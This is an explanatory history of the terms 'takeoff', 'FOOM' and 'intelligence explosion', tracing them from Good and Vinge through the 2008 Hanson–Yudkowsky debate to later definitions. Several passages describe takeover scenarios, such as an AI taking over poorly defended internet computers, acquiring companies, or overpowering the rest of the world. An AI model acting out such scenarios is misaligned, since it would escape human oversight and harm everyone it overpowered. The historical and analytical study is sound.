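# FOOM, takeoff and timelines: how forum words for AI's future entered company and government statements

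## The idea the words describe, and the first talk of hard and soft takeoff

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), "takeoff" means the passage from AI about as capable as people to AI far beyond them. People use the word, along with "FOOM", "timelines", "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", to argue about what happens when machines can improve machines. Most of these terms took shape on a few mailing lists and blogs between 1998 and 2008, and much of their history can be traced, sometimes to the day.

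People inside AI companies now use these words in public. In July 2026, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support international work on tools to control the pace of automated AI development. One signatory wrote there of "the coming intelligence explosion", using a term from 1965. "Takeoff" is just as common among people who study AI risk. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, gives its "classic definition" as the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI about as capable as people across most mental work) to superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at nearly all of it). She calls both end points "very slippery". She also suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI soon, followed by a very slow takeoff, in which case much of the policy disagreement comes from different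 expectations about takeoff.

### The loop

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism behind AI takeoff decades before anyone argued about its speed. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Luke Muehlhauser, in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments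 about AI as a danger, finds the idea in Good's writing from 1959, before Good used the phrase.

The argument has a gap, because a machine able to design a better one might improve on itself only slightly or take a long time to do it, and Good's passage gives neither a rate nor a duration. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, machines can keep improving without anything that looks like an explosion.

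Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction novelist, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He argued that minds greater than ours would speed up progress, probably including the creation of even greater minds "on a still-shorter time scale". Besides AI, he listed three other routes to superhuman intelligence, which were large computer networks that "wake up", computer interfaces so close that their users could be considered superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

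Vinge called this event "the Singularity" and "the runaway". He did not say precisely how long it would take. He wrote that the change might come in the blink of an eye, then asked what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first such machine, and answered only with an analogy to the rise of humankind. He also described how the event might never happen. In that scenario, engineers never manage to automate the complicated design work needed for faster hardware, hardware performance levels off, and no machine ever wakes up.

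### How much depends on the returns

A one-line equation shows why the gap in Good's argument matters:

dI/dt = c · I^k

Here I is the machine's intelligence, set to 1 at the start, and t is time in years. The constant c sets the initial pace, and k determines how strongly current intelligence affects further gains. This is an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody has a unit for I, and k could change as I rises.

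If c = 0.5 a year and k = 0.5, more intelligence speeds up progress with diminishing returns, and the level reaches 2.25 after two years. With the same c and k = 1, growth is exponential and the level doubles every 1.4 years. With k = 2, the first doubling takes a year, the next six months and the one after that three months, and the level goes to infinity at year two.

| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
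|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

After one year the three columns are still fairly close, so someone watching from inside would have trouble telling which curve they were on.

Steps that keep getting shorter are faster than exponential and need a k above 1, although Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway". Dan Clemmensen, another early writer, got this right in *Paths to the Singularity* (1996), where the curve of progress changes from an exponential to a "hyper-exponential". Clemmensen adds that this is not actually a mathematical singularity. Any physical machine would reach some limit first, so the infinity in the last column only marks where the equation stops describing anything.

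The exponent alone does not determine how quickly growth happens, so a forecaster who expects growth "faster than exponential" is not necessarily predicting that it will be quick. With k = 1.1 and the same c, growth takes 20 years to reach infinity. A plain exponential with c = 50 doubles about every five days and grows more than sixtyfold in a month.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), then a young writer on AI, worked out a more detailed version in words. It related the AI's intelligence, the efficiency of its code, and the computing power it runs on. More intelligence lets the AI write more efficient code, and more efficient code raises its intelligence on the same hardware. If the gains in efficiency shrink toward zero, the AI has hit a bottleneck. If each gain in intelligence brings an equal or larger one, the reaction sustains itself. Yudkowsky noted that opinions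 differed on whether such a reaction goes on forever, reaches infinity in finite time, or dies out unimaginably far above the human level.

He was answering the philosopher Max More, who had no doubt that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead at once to something drastically smarter. Yudkowsky granted that this might be right. All people operate at roughly the same level of intelligence, which could mean that a universal bottleneck sits exactly there. His reply was that people are poor evidence for it, because a brain does not redesign itself: genes lay down the wiring, and the person's own intelligence has no hand in the work. He guessed that an AI would stall somewhere below the human level, while it still could not understand its own architecture, and would then pass people in a "sharp snap upwards". In terms of the equation, k would stay low for a long stretch and then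 rise. (He called all this a series of educated guesses, and it was; he had no AI to measure.)

### Four questions that the words mix

People who disagree about takeoff may be disagreeing about any of four things.

- When does it start? Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 answers this and says nothing about what comes afterwards. "Timelines" later became the word for forecasts of this kind.
- How long does it last? An answer needs a finishing line as well as a starting line. Vinge separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality, and doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight in a thousand years of running at high speed. The passage to weak superhumanity could be over long before the passage to the strong kind.
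- Does capability jump? The curve with k = 2 never does. It passes through every value on the way up, although it goes from 20 to anything you like in about the last five weeks. Yudkowsky's snap after a long stall is much closer to a jump.
- Does one project pull ahead, or does the whole economy move along with it?

People disagreed early about the last question. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky for his best argument for "explosive growth", meaning sudden, very rapid growth of the world economy. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) answered that he neither knew nor cared about that. He expected people with neural enhancements or machine minds to solve a few hard technical problems and so produce a superintelligence with a billion times a human's raw power. The two men were predicting different kinds of thing, and both could have been right. Yudkowsky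 (2013) later gave the question its own heading, "Local versus Distributed Intelligence Explosions", in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

The answers can vary independently. AI might match people next year and then take thirty years to surpass them, in small steps and in every country at once. Or it might not match people until 2090 and then surpass them within a week, in a single building.

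### September 1998

Hanson's question to Yudkowsky came out of a discussion Hanson had set up. He thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. Hanson (1998) recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. For two weeks from 6 September, anyone could join in on the Extropians list, a mailing list launched in 1991 for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

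On 16 September Hanson forwarded a message from Vinge to the list. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) reduced his claim to two statements, that superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that progress after that would be harder to understand than any past advance. "For planning purposes" he sorted the possible futures into three: the singularity does not happen (or nobody can recognise it), "a hard takeoff", and "a soft takeoff". He did not define either kind of takeoff or say how long either would take.

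He ranked the outcomes he thought likely, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" first. His second was no singularity at all, because people never get beyond software engineering as they know it and fail to manage the complexity. Intelligence amplification, the improvement of human minds by technology, tied for third with "Metaman", named after Gregory Stock's book about people and machines merging into a global organism.

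The top entry addresses both length and concentration, describing a very quick change spread over a great many small connected systems. For Vinge, "hard" did not imply a single AI in a single laboratory, as many later readers assume. The other entries do not divide neatly into hard and soft. Vinge noted that amplification might be slow to develop and explosive once it happened, while Metaman would probably bring a very "gentle" take off. Adding up the entries therefore does not give his odds for a hard takeoff against a soft one.

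### How sure the dating is

Vinge's message is the earliest dated use of the pair known here with any confidence, but he may well not have coined it. A few days earlier, on 12 September, Yudkowsky (1998) had already used the metaphor in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, telling the list that enhancing human intelligence has "a relatively long takeoff time". He reasoned that enhancement is a two-stage loop, since technology must raise intelligence before intelligence can improve technology, whereas an AI that rewrites itself has a loop of one step. The neurosurgical methods he had in mind also needed years and had to begin in infancy. His *Singularity Analysis*, which grew out of the same discussion, also contains the words "before reaching takeoff".

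Other labels were also in use then. The day after Vinge's message, Yudkowsky called people who shared his view "Strong Singularitarians" and contrasted the "Strong Singularity" with the "Soft". On 18 September, Hanson (1998) asked in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* whether it was clear that they all meant the same thing by "strong singularity".

Clemmensen's essay, last updated in April 1996, describes a hard takeoff without using the term. An entity slightly smarter than any person, made of software on the internet with human collaborators, rewrites its own code until it has made the best use of every computer it can reach, which takes a few hours at most. It then acquires companies and orders machine tools, which would take a human-level planner between a few days and three weeks but might take the entity only hours. Clemmensen called the process a "rapid feedback loop". The essay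 survives because the novelist Damien Broderick kept a copy and reposted it in 2002 on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky had started for people already comfortable with such ideas.

The main reason for doubt is that the archives are incomplete. Muehlhauser reports that subscribers to the Extropians list had agreed to keep their discussions private, and that he could collect posts only from 1998 onward. A reader then noticed that the archive he had used also held posts from 1996 and 1997. Still, someone could have written "hard takeoff" on that list at any time after 1991 and left no public trace. Vinge didn't explain the words, which is weak evidence that his readers already knew them.

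### The first definitions

The first definition with a length of time in it came from the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000 and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length proposal for building benevolent AI, ends with a glossary. Under "hard takeoff" he describes a scenario in which a mind goes from prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to "strong transhumanity or superintelligence" and does so "over the course of days or hours". (MIRI later reset the document under its new name, and the entry now links to a MIRI web page, so at least the references are newer than 2001.)

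This definition is much narrower than Vinge's heading, because it specifies a start, an end and a duration. It also refers to "a mind", in the singular, whereas Vinge had expected a distributed system. The glossary has no entry for "soft takeoff", which fits the document's purpose, since its design rules had to hold up in a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky illustrated the term "Friendly AI" with the sentence "The first AI to undergo a hard takeoff had better be a Friendly AI." He also called a system "Singularity-safed" if the immediate start of a hard takeoff would not automatically mean catastrophe. One way to achieve this was a "controlled ascent" feature, which would save the program and freeze it if its improvement suddenly sped up.

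Others treated hardness as a matter of degree. In *Re: singularity logic loop*, a post to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (2002) quoted and answered a member who recalled talk of soft and hard takeoffs at the Extro-5 meeting. The "hardest takeoff" the member knew of was one in which an AI writes all the remaining software itself in the last few minutes.

Vinge gave his own definitions in a conference talk seven years after his message to the list (Vinge, 2005). In a soft takeoff, the complete transition takes years, and people might still debate exactly when it began and ended. A hard takeoff happens in a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours, and without obvious precursors". The lack of obvious precursors is a new condition, and it concerns warning more than speed. Vinge compared the onset of a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, and said it was quite possibly beyond any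 rational planning. He suggested it might come about as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup that nobody quite intended, or at the chaotic climax of an arms race.

He found it very hard to be optimistic about any of that, but he saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff. So he recommended research on intelligence amplification. He conceded that this might not slow the transition, but thought it might let researchers keep up with events and give them some control. He also took seriously a friend's objection that humans carry millions of years of violent evolutionary baggage, and that machines built from scratch could be less destructive. He allowed that there might be no takeoff of either kind, because the best that software can do might rise only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If hardware then kept doubling on a steady schedule, software would improve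 at a constant rate, which is the equation above with k = 0.

### "The Takeoff" as a name for the whole event

Up to this point, "takeoff" had meant a way for the singularity to happen. The internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton, who had published one of Vinge's novels in hypertext form, wanted "takeoff" to replace "singularity", a word he had disliked for years. In *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, Templeton (2004) objected that mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function has no defined value, while Vinge's transition follows a continuous path. As an example of gradual change, he noted that nobody can name the second when language capable of Shakespeare arose. He also objected that the word means nothing to readers without mathematics.

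Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute replied that Templeton was assuming a change slow enough for people to keep up with. In a "hard takeoff", Atkins wrote, people could look back and point to a period of 75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed. Atkins was responding to a point about continuity, but his example concerns only how long the change takes, and a short change can still be continuous.

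By March 2008 Templeton had a candidate, "The Takeoff", which he proposed in *Better word than "singularity"* (Templeton, 2008). The term suggested leaving the ground for a new realm with a sudden acceleration. He recommended it partly because, he wrote, students of the subject already spoke regularly of hard and soft takeoffs. His main worry was that it might be too mild. One reader, Andreas Ehn, defended "singularity" with arithmetic. If machines as clever as people take two years to double computing speed, the faster machines need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and the speed becomes infinite within four years. (This is the k = 2 case again, with c = 0.25.) Ehn added that the argument assumes computation has no physical limits, which he called a big assumption.

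None of this gave the pair a fixed meaning. The wiki of LessWrong, the community site that grew in 2009 out of Yudkowsky's blogging, later carried definitions with different boundaries. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* has soft takeoffs lasting years or decades and hard ones lasting "minutes, days, or months". Three cases show how far apart the definitions are:

| The passage takes | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Vinge, 2005 | LessWrong Wiki |
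|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | hard | hard, if nothing gave warning | hard |
| Three months | not hard | neither hard nor soft | hard |
| Three years | not hard | soft | soft |

Two people who both expect AI to outgrow humanity over three months could therefore disagree about whether that is a hard takeoff, and neither would be misusing the term. Later writers tried to fix this by defining fast and slow numerically. The wiki's entry also combines three properties in one term, describing a hard takeoff as a fast, abrupt and "local" increase in capability. Requiring the increase to be local, or concentrated, excludes the distributed hard takeoff that Vinge had thought most likely in 1998. The entry gives an AI "going FOOM" as a synonym, an expression from the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, the blog about human reasoning where both then wrote.

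## FOOM in the debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

The earliest dated use of "foom" for a runaway AI is in the title of a blog post by Robin Hanson, who thought such an AI very unlikely. In November and December 2008, he and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world. MIRI collected the posts and some of the comments in an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

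On 18 November Hanson wrote that it was up to Yudkowsky to show why he expected "a single suddenly superpowerful AI". When no answer came, he wrote out Yudkowsky's argument himself in a post called "AI Go Foom". LessWrong's *[SEQ RERUN] AI Go Foom*, part of a later series revisiting the old posts, dates it to 19 November. The e-book's date of 10 November must be a mistake, because the post begins by quoting the one from the 18th. Hanson used "Foom" only in the title and did not explain it. In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI which puts much of its thinking into improving itself follows a curve that is "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)".

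Hanson may not have invented the word "foom". He and Yudkowsky had discussed the subject in person at a conference in Oxford not long before, and nothing in Yudkowsky's comment suggests that the word was new to him. When Hanson seemed to credit him with the idea behind it, hard takeoff, Yudkowsky pointed to I. J. Good and said he himself was "hardly its inventor".

Despite the capitals, FOOM is a sound effect and not an acronym. That confused people. In an undated comment under Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), one of the main posts in the debate, a reader asks what the letters stand for. Others explained that it was a noise, and one wondered why nobody had picked something louder, like "BOOM". Some people later complained that a pet name makes a serious idea sound silly. (It may, but "Brexit" started as a play on "Grexit" and did well enough.)

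### Yudkowsky's case: an optimiser that improves itself

Yudkowsky measured the power of a mind by its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Jumbling the parts of a car at random will almost never produce anything that drives, so a process that reliably produces cars is doing a lot of what he called optimisation. Natural selection also optimises, but much more slowly.

Yudkowsky then distinguished the process that does the optimising from the things it produces. Natural selection has made cats, which are far more complicated than mutation and reproduction, but cats do not improve natural selection. Scientists build on each other's discoveries, but with roughly the same brains as the first farmers. He thought the exceptions, such as the evolution of sex and the invention of writing, were rare and important enough to mark off the epochs of history. An AI able to rewrite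 its own code would remove the separation altogether.

He explained the effect with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed, a graph of distance against time is a straight line, but if its speed is proportional to how far it has already gone, the graph is an exponential curve. *Hard Takeoff* makes the same point with a bond whose owner reinvests the interest.

Exponential growth can be slow, so Yudkowsky needed a further step to argue for FOOM. He argued that a whole chain of such loops should either peter out or run away. A smooth climb at a pace comfortable for people would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. He noted that a 2 GHz processor core performs about 10^15 operations in a week and 10^19 in a century, a difference of a factor of about 5,000, which he considered a narrow window. If possible takeoff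 speeds range over many more orders of magnitude than that, few of them will fall between a week and a century.

A commenter called Phil objected that somebody who can't make quantitative predictions shouldn't claim that a foom might take an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that you can estimate the size of the keyhole an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing the asteroid's exact path. Phil replied with a stronger argument. He said that people will do all the work on the AI at the start, possibly for years, and that the AI will then depend on the human economy for its parts. Its speed will therefore be tied to human timescales at first, which the keyhole argument leaves out. Another reader noted that the rate constant in Yudkowsky's equation can take any value, and that no particular value separates fast from slow.

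Yudkowsky also argued from the difference between chimpanzees and humans, who share about 95% of their DNA. Human brains are about three times as large as those of a typical primate of our size, but humans can do vastly more. He suggested this might mean that general intelligence has a threshold, and that a mind becomes far more powerful once the last necessary component is in place. He called this "only a light suggestion", since five million years is long enough for a lot of complex adaptation. He was more confident that steeply diminishing returns had not set in by the human level, because evolution didn't need exponentially more brain for each step up in intelligence.

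Hanson wrote in December that he had yet to understand this argument. He said a real foom requires the loop to be much stronger than everything working against it. Yudkowsky replied that human thinking has visible flaws, and that not wasting time on red herrings and silly ideas would speed up the mental part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. This limited point seems right, because visible flaws show that thinking could improve beyond the human level but not how hard that improvement would be.

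*Hard Takeoff* adds a third argument, about what Yudkowsky called resource bonanzas and overhangs. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it already has in mind. It then takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet, or legally rents a great many. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, those fifty years would become five. Each later improvement would also run on the larger machine, so it would help more with the next one. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile of uranium, which follows the same physics at every size but starts a chain reaction once it is large enough.

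Yudkowsky gave no figure in *Hard Takeoff* for how long the whole process would last. He gave a speed comparison only for hardware, writing that hominid brains grew fivefold in about five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He expected the "real FOOM" once an AI could do AI theory, such as by rewriting the field's standard textbook, but he declined to predict its course in numbers. The usual time scale comes from another of his posts in the debate, where he said that "fast" meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

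### Hanson's case: one project against everyone else

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

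Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few teams have had such a head start on such an important technology, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without displacing much of anything. Hanson doubted that this would have changed even if Engelbart could have seen modern software. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

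Yudkowsky answered that what matters is how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. He thought this largely explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. On his theory, Engelbart's tools were a weak test because they did not change the brains of the people using them.

Hanson also argued from the history of growth. He counted perhaps four times when a much faster kind of growth began: with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the pattern held, the next transition would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to a month. He estimated a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before.

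Yudkowsky did not think anyone could learn much about self-improving AI from a list that included farming. He had been asked in 1998, well before the debate, where his conclusions came from if not from analogy with other kinds of growing intelligence, and he replied that nature contained no self-enhancing intelligences to compare with. By 2012 he was calling such arguments "reference class tennis", a complaint that Hanson quoted at the start of *Foom Debate, Again* (Hanson, 2013). But Yudkowsky also relied on comparisons, and in June 2008 he had conceded that his own picture of optimisation folding in on itself was "still mere analogic reasoning".

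Hanson also expected a fast and unfamiliar future, since an economy that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year. He and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its risks were already worth considering. Hanson said they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

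To explain why one project would not pull far ahead of the others, Hanson listed factors that make competitors more or less unequal, such as how much depends on a few crucial design choices, whether firms need one another's products, and how easily information leaks. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every rival form on Earth, but the first farmers and the first industrialists did not wipe out their rivals. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked, so others could see what they were doing and copy it. He had framed the post around the "friendliness" of the winner, and Yudkowsky told him that he should have called it "Local vs. Global Takeoff".

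Suppose, for illustration, that a project has a ten-thousandth of the resources of the rest of the world and doubles them every month. When it overtakes everyone else then depends on how fast they grow. If they double every fifteen years, about the pace of the world economy when Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, the project overtakes them in a little over 13 months. If they double every two months, it needs about 27 months. If they also double every month, it never catches up, even though the world is changing faster than anyone has ever seen.

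An exchange on Yudkowsky's post of 11 December, which listed his positions without arguing for them, is the clearest evidence that speed was secondary. He wrote there that his core argument would hold even if foom took two years rather than a week. Hanson replied that if people could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky reminded him that they were "still talking about a local foom", and said that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. By Vinge's later definition, in which a soft takeoff takes years, they were now arguing about whether a soft takeoff could let one project take over the world.

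### Four claims in one word

By the end of 2008 anyone who predicted a foom was usually making four claims at once.

- The AI redesigns itself, and each improvement helps it to find the next.
- This happens quickly, typically in days or weeks.
- It happens inside one project that starts out small, while other projects fall behind.
- The result is powerful enough to overcome everyone else put together.

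Rapid AI improvement and the concentration of power can happen separately. AI systems across the economy might improve one another very quickly without any of them pulling ahead. A single company might also gain overwhelming power over twenty years, mostly by buying its rivals.

During the debate Hanson kept trying to pin down all four. In *Stuck In Throat* (Hanson, 2008) he summarised Yudkowsky as saying that a stupid AI starts out slow and quiet, then "fooms" from much stupider to much smarter than people in less than a week, and can suddenly take over the world. By then "foom" had become a verb. In Hanson's summary, the AI outruns society because it can change its basic mental architecture and people can't change theirs.

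In December Yudkowsky told Hanson that it might take "some number of years" to push the AI to a critical point. From there he expected two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule), and more after that. The summary's figure of a week could therefore describe at most the last part of this process. Later in the same exchange, Hanson explained how he was counting orders of magnitude. He reasoned that the world contains about ten billion people, so an AI able to take it over must be something like ten orders of magnitude more capable than one person.

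In the same passage as his "weeks or hours", Yudkowsky wrote that FOOM meant "way the hell smarter than anything else around", and able to quickly deliver advances that would take people decades. One reader found it odd to define FOOM as a level of ability, and proposed keeping the word for rapid progress. The reader allowed that Yudkowsky might have been describing the product of a foom and not the process. Another reader could easily believe that a human-level AI might become superhuman within two years, but thought "weeks or hours" sounded like a crank's claim. A third said that it isn't a FOOM if people remain in the loop and each round takes years. For at least these last two readers, speed was essential to the word's meaning, although Yudkowsky had told Hanson that two years would be enough.

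Hanson, the sceptic, gave the most complete definition nine years later, in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Hanson, 2017). In his scenario, a small team finds a big innovation in its AI's architecture. The improved system helps the team find several related innovations quickly, while other teams improve much less. The AI then becomes better than the rest of the world combined at some key task, such as stealing resources or innovating, and in effect takes over. All this happens within "hours to months". Hanson also allowed a version in which the AI crosses a natural threshold, so he no longer treated self-redesign as strictly necessary. He did require a single small project, and wrote that someone who expects very smart machines soon, or a world of machines that innovates much faster than today's, does not necessarily believe in foom.

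The distinction mattered to Hanson because he thought that if many systems grew together, law, competition and social norms could restrain an AI as they restrain firms and governments now. A foom would escape those restraints, and safety would depend on how one system was designed before the foom began. Because he thought a foom was unlikely, Hanson saw much less reason for society to put effort into AI risk early. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he still held that it was the wrong time for a large effort, partly because people would understand the problem better later.

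### The word after 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, and the transcript takes up about sixty pages of the e-book. MIRI put "Foom" on the cover, which introduced the word to people who had never followed the blog. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, welcomed the free e-book and agreed with Hanson on one point, that superintelligence, if it came, would be gradual and decentralised, not a sudden "foom" that gave somebody "a dramatic first-mover advantage".

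In 2014 Hanson read *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and complained that Bostrom mostly assumed a foom instead of arguing for one. Hanson's argument had hardly changed. He said a project can't grow to take over the world unless it innovates faster than the rest of the world, where everyone is already trying as hard as they can. Better software helps in writing better software, but if it helps outsiders nearly as much, the project gains little on them. A project could keep its discoveries secret, but it would then give up the revenue from selling them.

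Hanson thought that a mind good at many things needs thousands of good parts, and that nobody can improve them all in one place. In his analogy, someone in the year 1000 who heard that "industry" was coming and involved iron and coal might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. Hanson had also worked in AI for nine years and never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. But that experience ended around 1994, before nearly everything that made later systems work.

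In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without any human games and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted this as evidence for his side. The program had become stronger without centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go, while Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than architecture. Its design was also simpler than that of earlier versions, and one laboratory had built it without relying on a market of suppliers.

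The speed of progress in Go impressed Yudkowsky most. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that hardly anyone bothered to compete with them. DeepMind's researchers did this by improving and simplifying the architecture, and the program did not redesign itself. He concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

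Hanson replied that computer science already had simple general tools that outperformed humans on particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool and saw no reason to think it was the last, or close to the last, that anyone would need. He repeated that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but the question for him was whether one small system could beat the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy.

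Go is a poor test of that, because its rules are fixed and a computer can play itself millions of times. Nobody can practice running a business that way. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system but noted that people had still needed centuries to learn to play it. If Hanson now thought the barrier was the difficulty of learning about the real world, Yudkowsky wanted that assumption written down and watched closely. A commenter suggested a fair test of the architecture question, which was whether AI systems keep gaining ability over the long run without becoming more complicated. The large language models that followed mostly support Yudkowsky's view on this, since a fairly uniform design proved able to handle a very wide range of tasks. But they also needed huge amounts of computing power and data, which fits badly with the idea of a small team surprising everyone.

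Yudkowsky admitted in the same post that he had been wrong in one respect. He would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its gains, because reality "held a more extreme position than I did". In 2021 he extended the admission to deep learning as a whole, the method behind AlphaGo and the language models. He wrote that over the 2010s such systems had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than his side of the debate with Hanson had implied.

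Yudkowsky presented this as an error in his own favour, and he was right about the speed of progress. The gains fit less well with the mechanism he had proposed, because people produced them by adding hardware, data and training. By then he himself distinguished the claim that a sufficiently advanced AI can reach superintelligence by its own efforts from the claim that ability might first rise a great deal just because developers increase the scale. He was nearly sure of the first claim, and said that the two developments might happen at about the same time without being the same event.

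### Foom as another word for fast

Outside these exchanges, people used the word more loosely. LessWrong Wiki, in a version last edited in December 2024, says AI takeoff is "casually referred to as AI FOOM". The same entry covers soft takeoffs, so the word no longer even implies speed. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post about a later dispute over takeoff, wrote "fast takeoff (ie sudden FOOM)". The description of a podcast episode, Hanson and Hanania's *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023), explained "foom" to a wider audience as a sudden superintelligence that improves itself quickly and might destroy humanity in pursuit of its goals. It did not mention one project leaving the others behind, the part Hanson had been arguing about since 2008.

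Others stretched the word the other way, to cover slower change. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critical post on LessWrong, keeps the old time scale of "days or hours" and defines foom as ending with humanity out of power. But a commenter on the post endorsed a "relatively-slow-foom", which keeps the feedback loop but gives up most of the speed. In this version, the first few generations of AI each take a few months and people help to build them.

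People who remember the debate still use FOOM in its full sense. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) described a scenario that had been common "a decade or two ago", in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months.

| Use of the word | Redesigns itself | Time | One project | Overwhelming power |
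|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson on Yudkowsky's view, 2008 | yes | under a week | yes | yes |
| Yudkowsky on Go programs, 2017 | no | two years | yes | no |
| Hanson, 2017 | usually | hours to months | yes | yes |
| Alexander, 2022 | not stated | sudden | not stated | not stated |
| "Relatively-slow-foom" | yes, with human help | months per generation | not stated | not stated |
| Byrnes, 2025 | yes | days to months | yes | superintelligence |

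Someone who uses "foom" in 2026 to mean only a fast takeoff keeps the claim about speed but drops the other three: that the AI redesigns itself, that it does so inside one project, and that it becomes able to overpower everyone else. In that loose sense, Hanson also predicted a foom in 2008. He expected a transition of a few years at most, after which the world economy would double every month or faster.

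## How fast and slow takeoff were defined and measured

From 2014, several writers tried to define "fast" and "slow" takeoff numerically. They chose different start and end points, and some measured something other than time. People who expect exactly the same events can therefore disagree about whether takeoff will be fast or slow.

### Bostrom's three speeds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom timed the passage from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists his three categories. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one lasts minutes to days. (A takeoff of three weeks falls into a gap.)

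The endpoint of a takeoff is defined less precisely than its duration. "Superintelligence" could mean a machine much better than any single person or one that outdoes the whole of civilisation, and an AI might reach the first level long before the second. AI Impacts, a research group, considers Bostrom's categories close to common usage but notes that the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

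Bostrom also gave a formula for the pace:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Intelligence rises at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. In made-up units, if optimisation power is 10 and recalcitrance is 5, intelligence rises by 2 a year. Doubling optimisation power raises that rate to 4, but if recalcitrance also doubles, the rate stays at 2.

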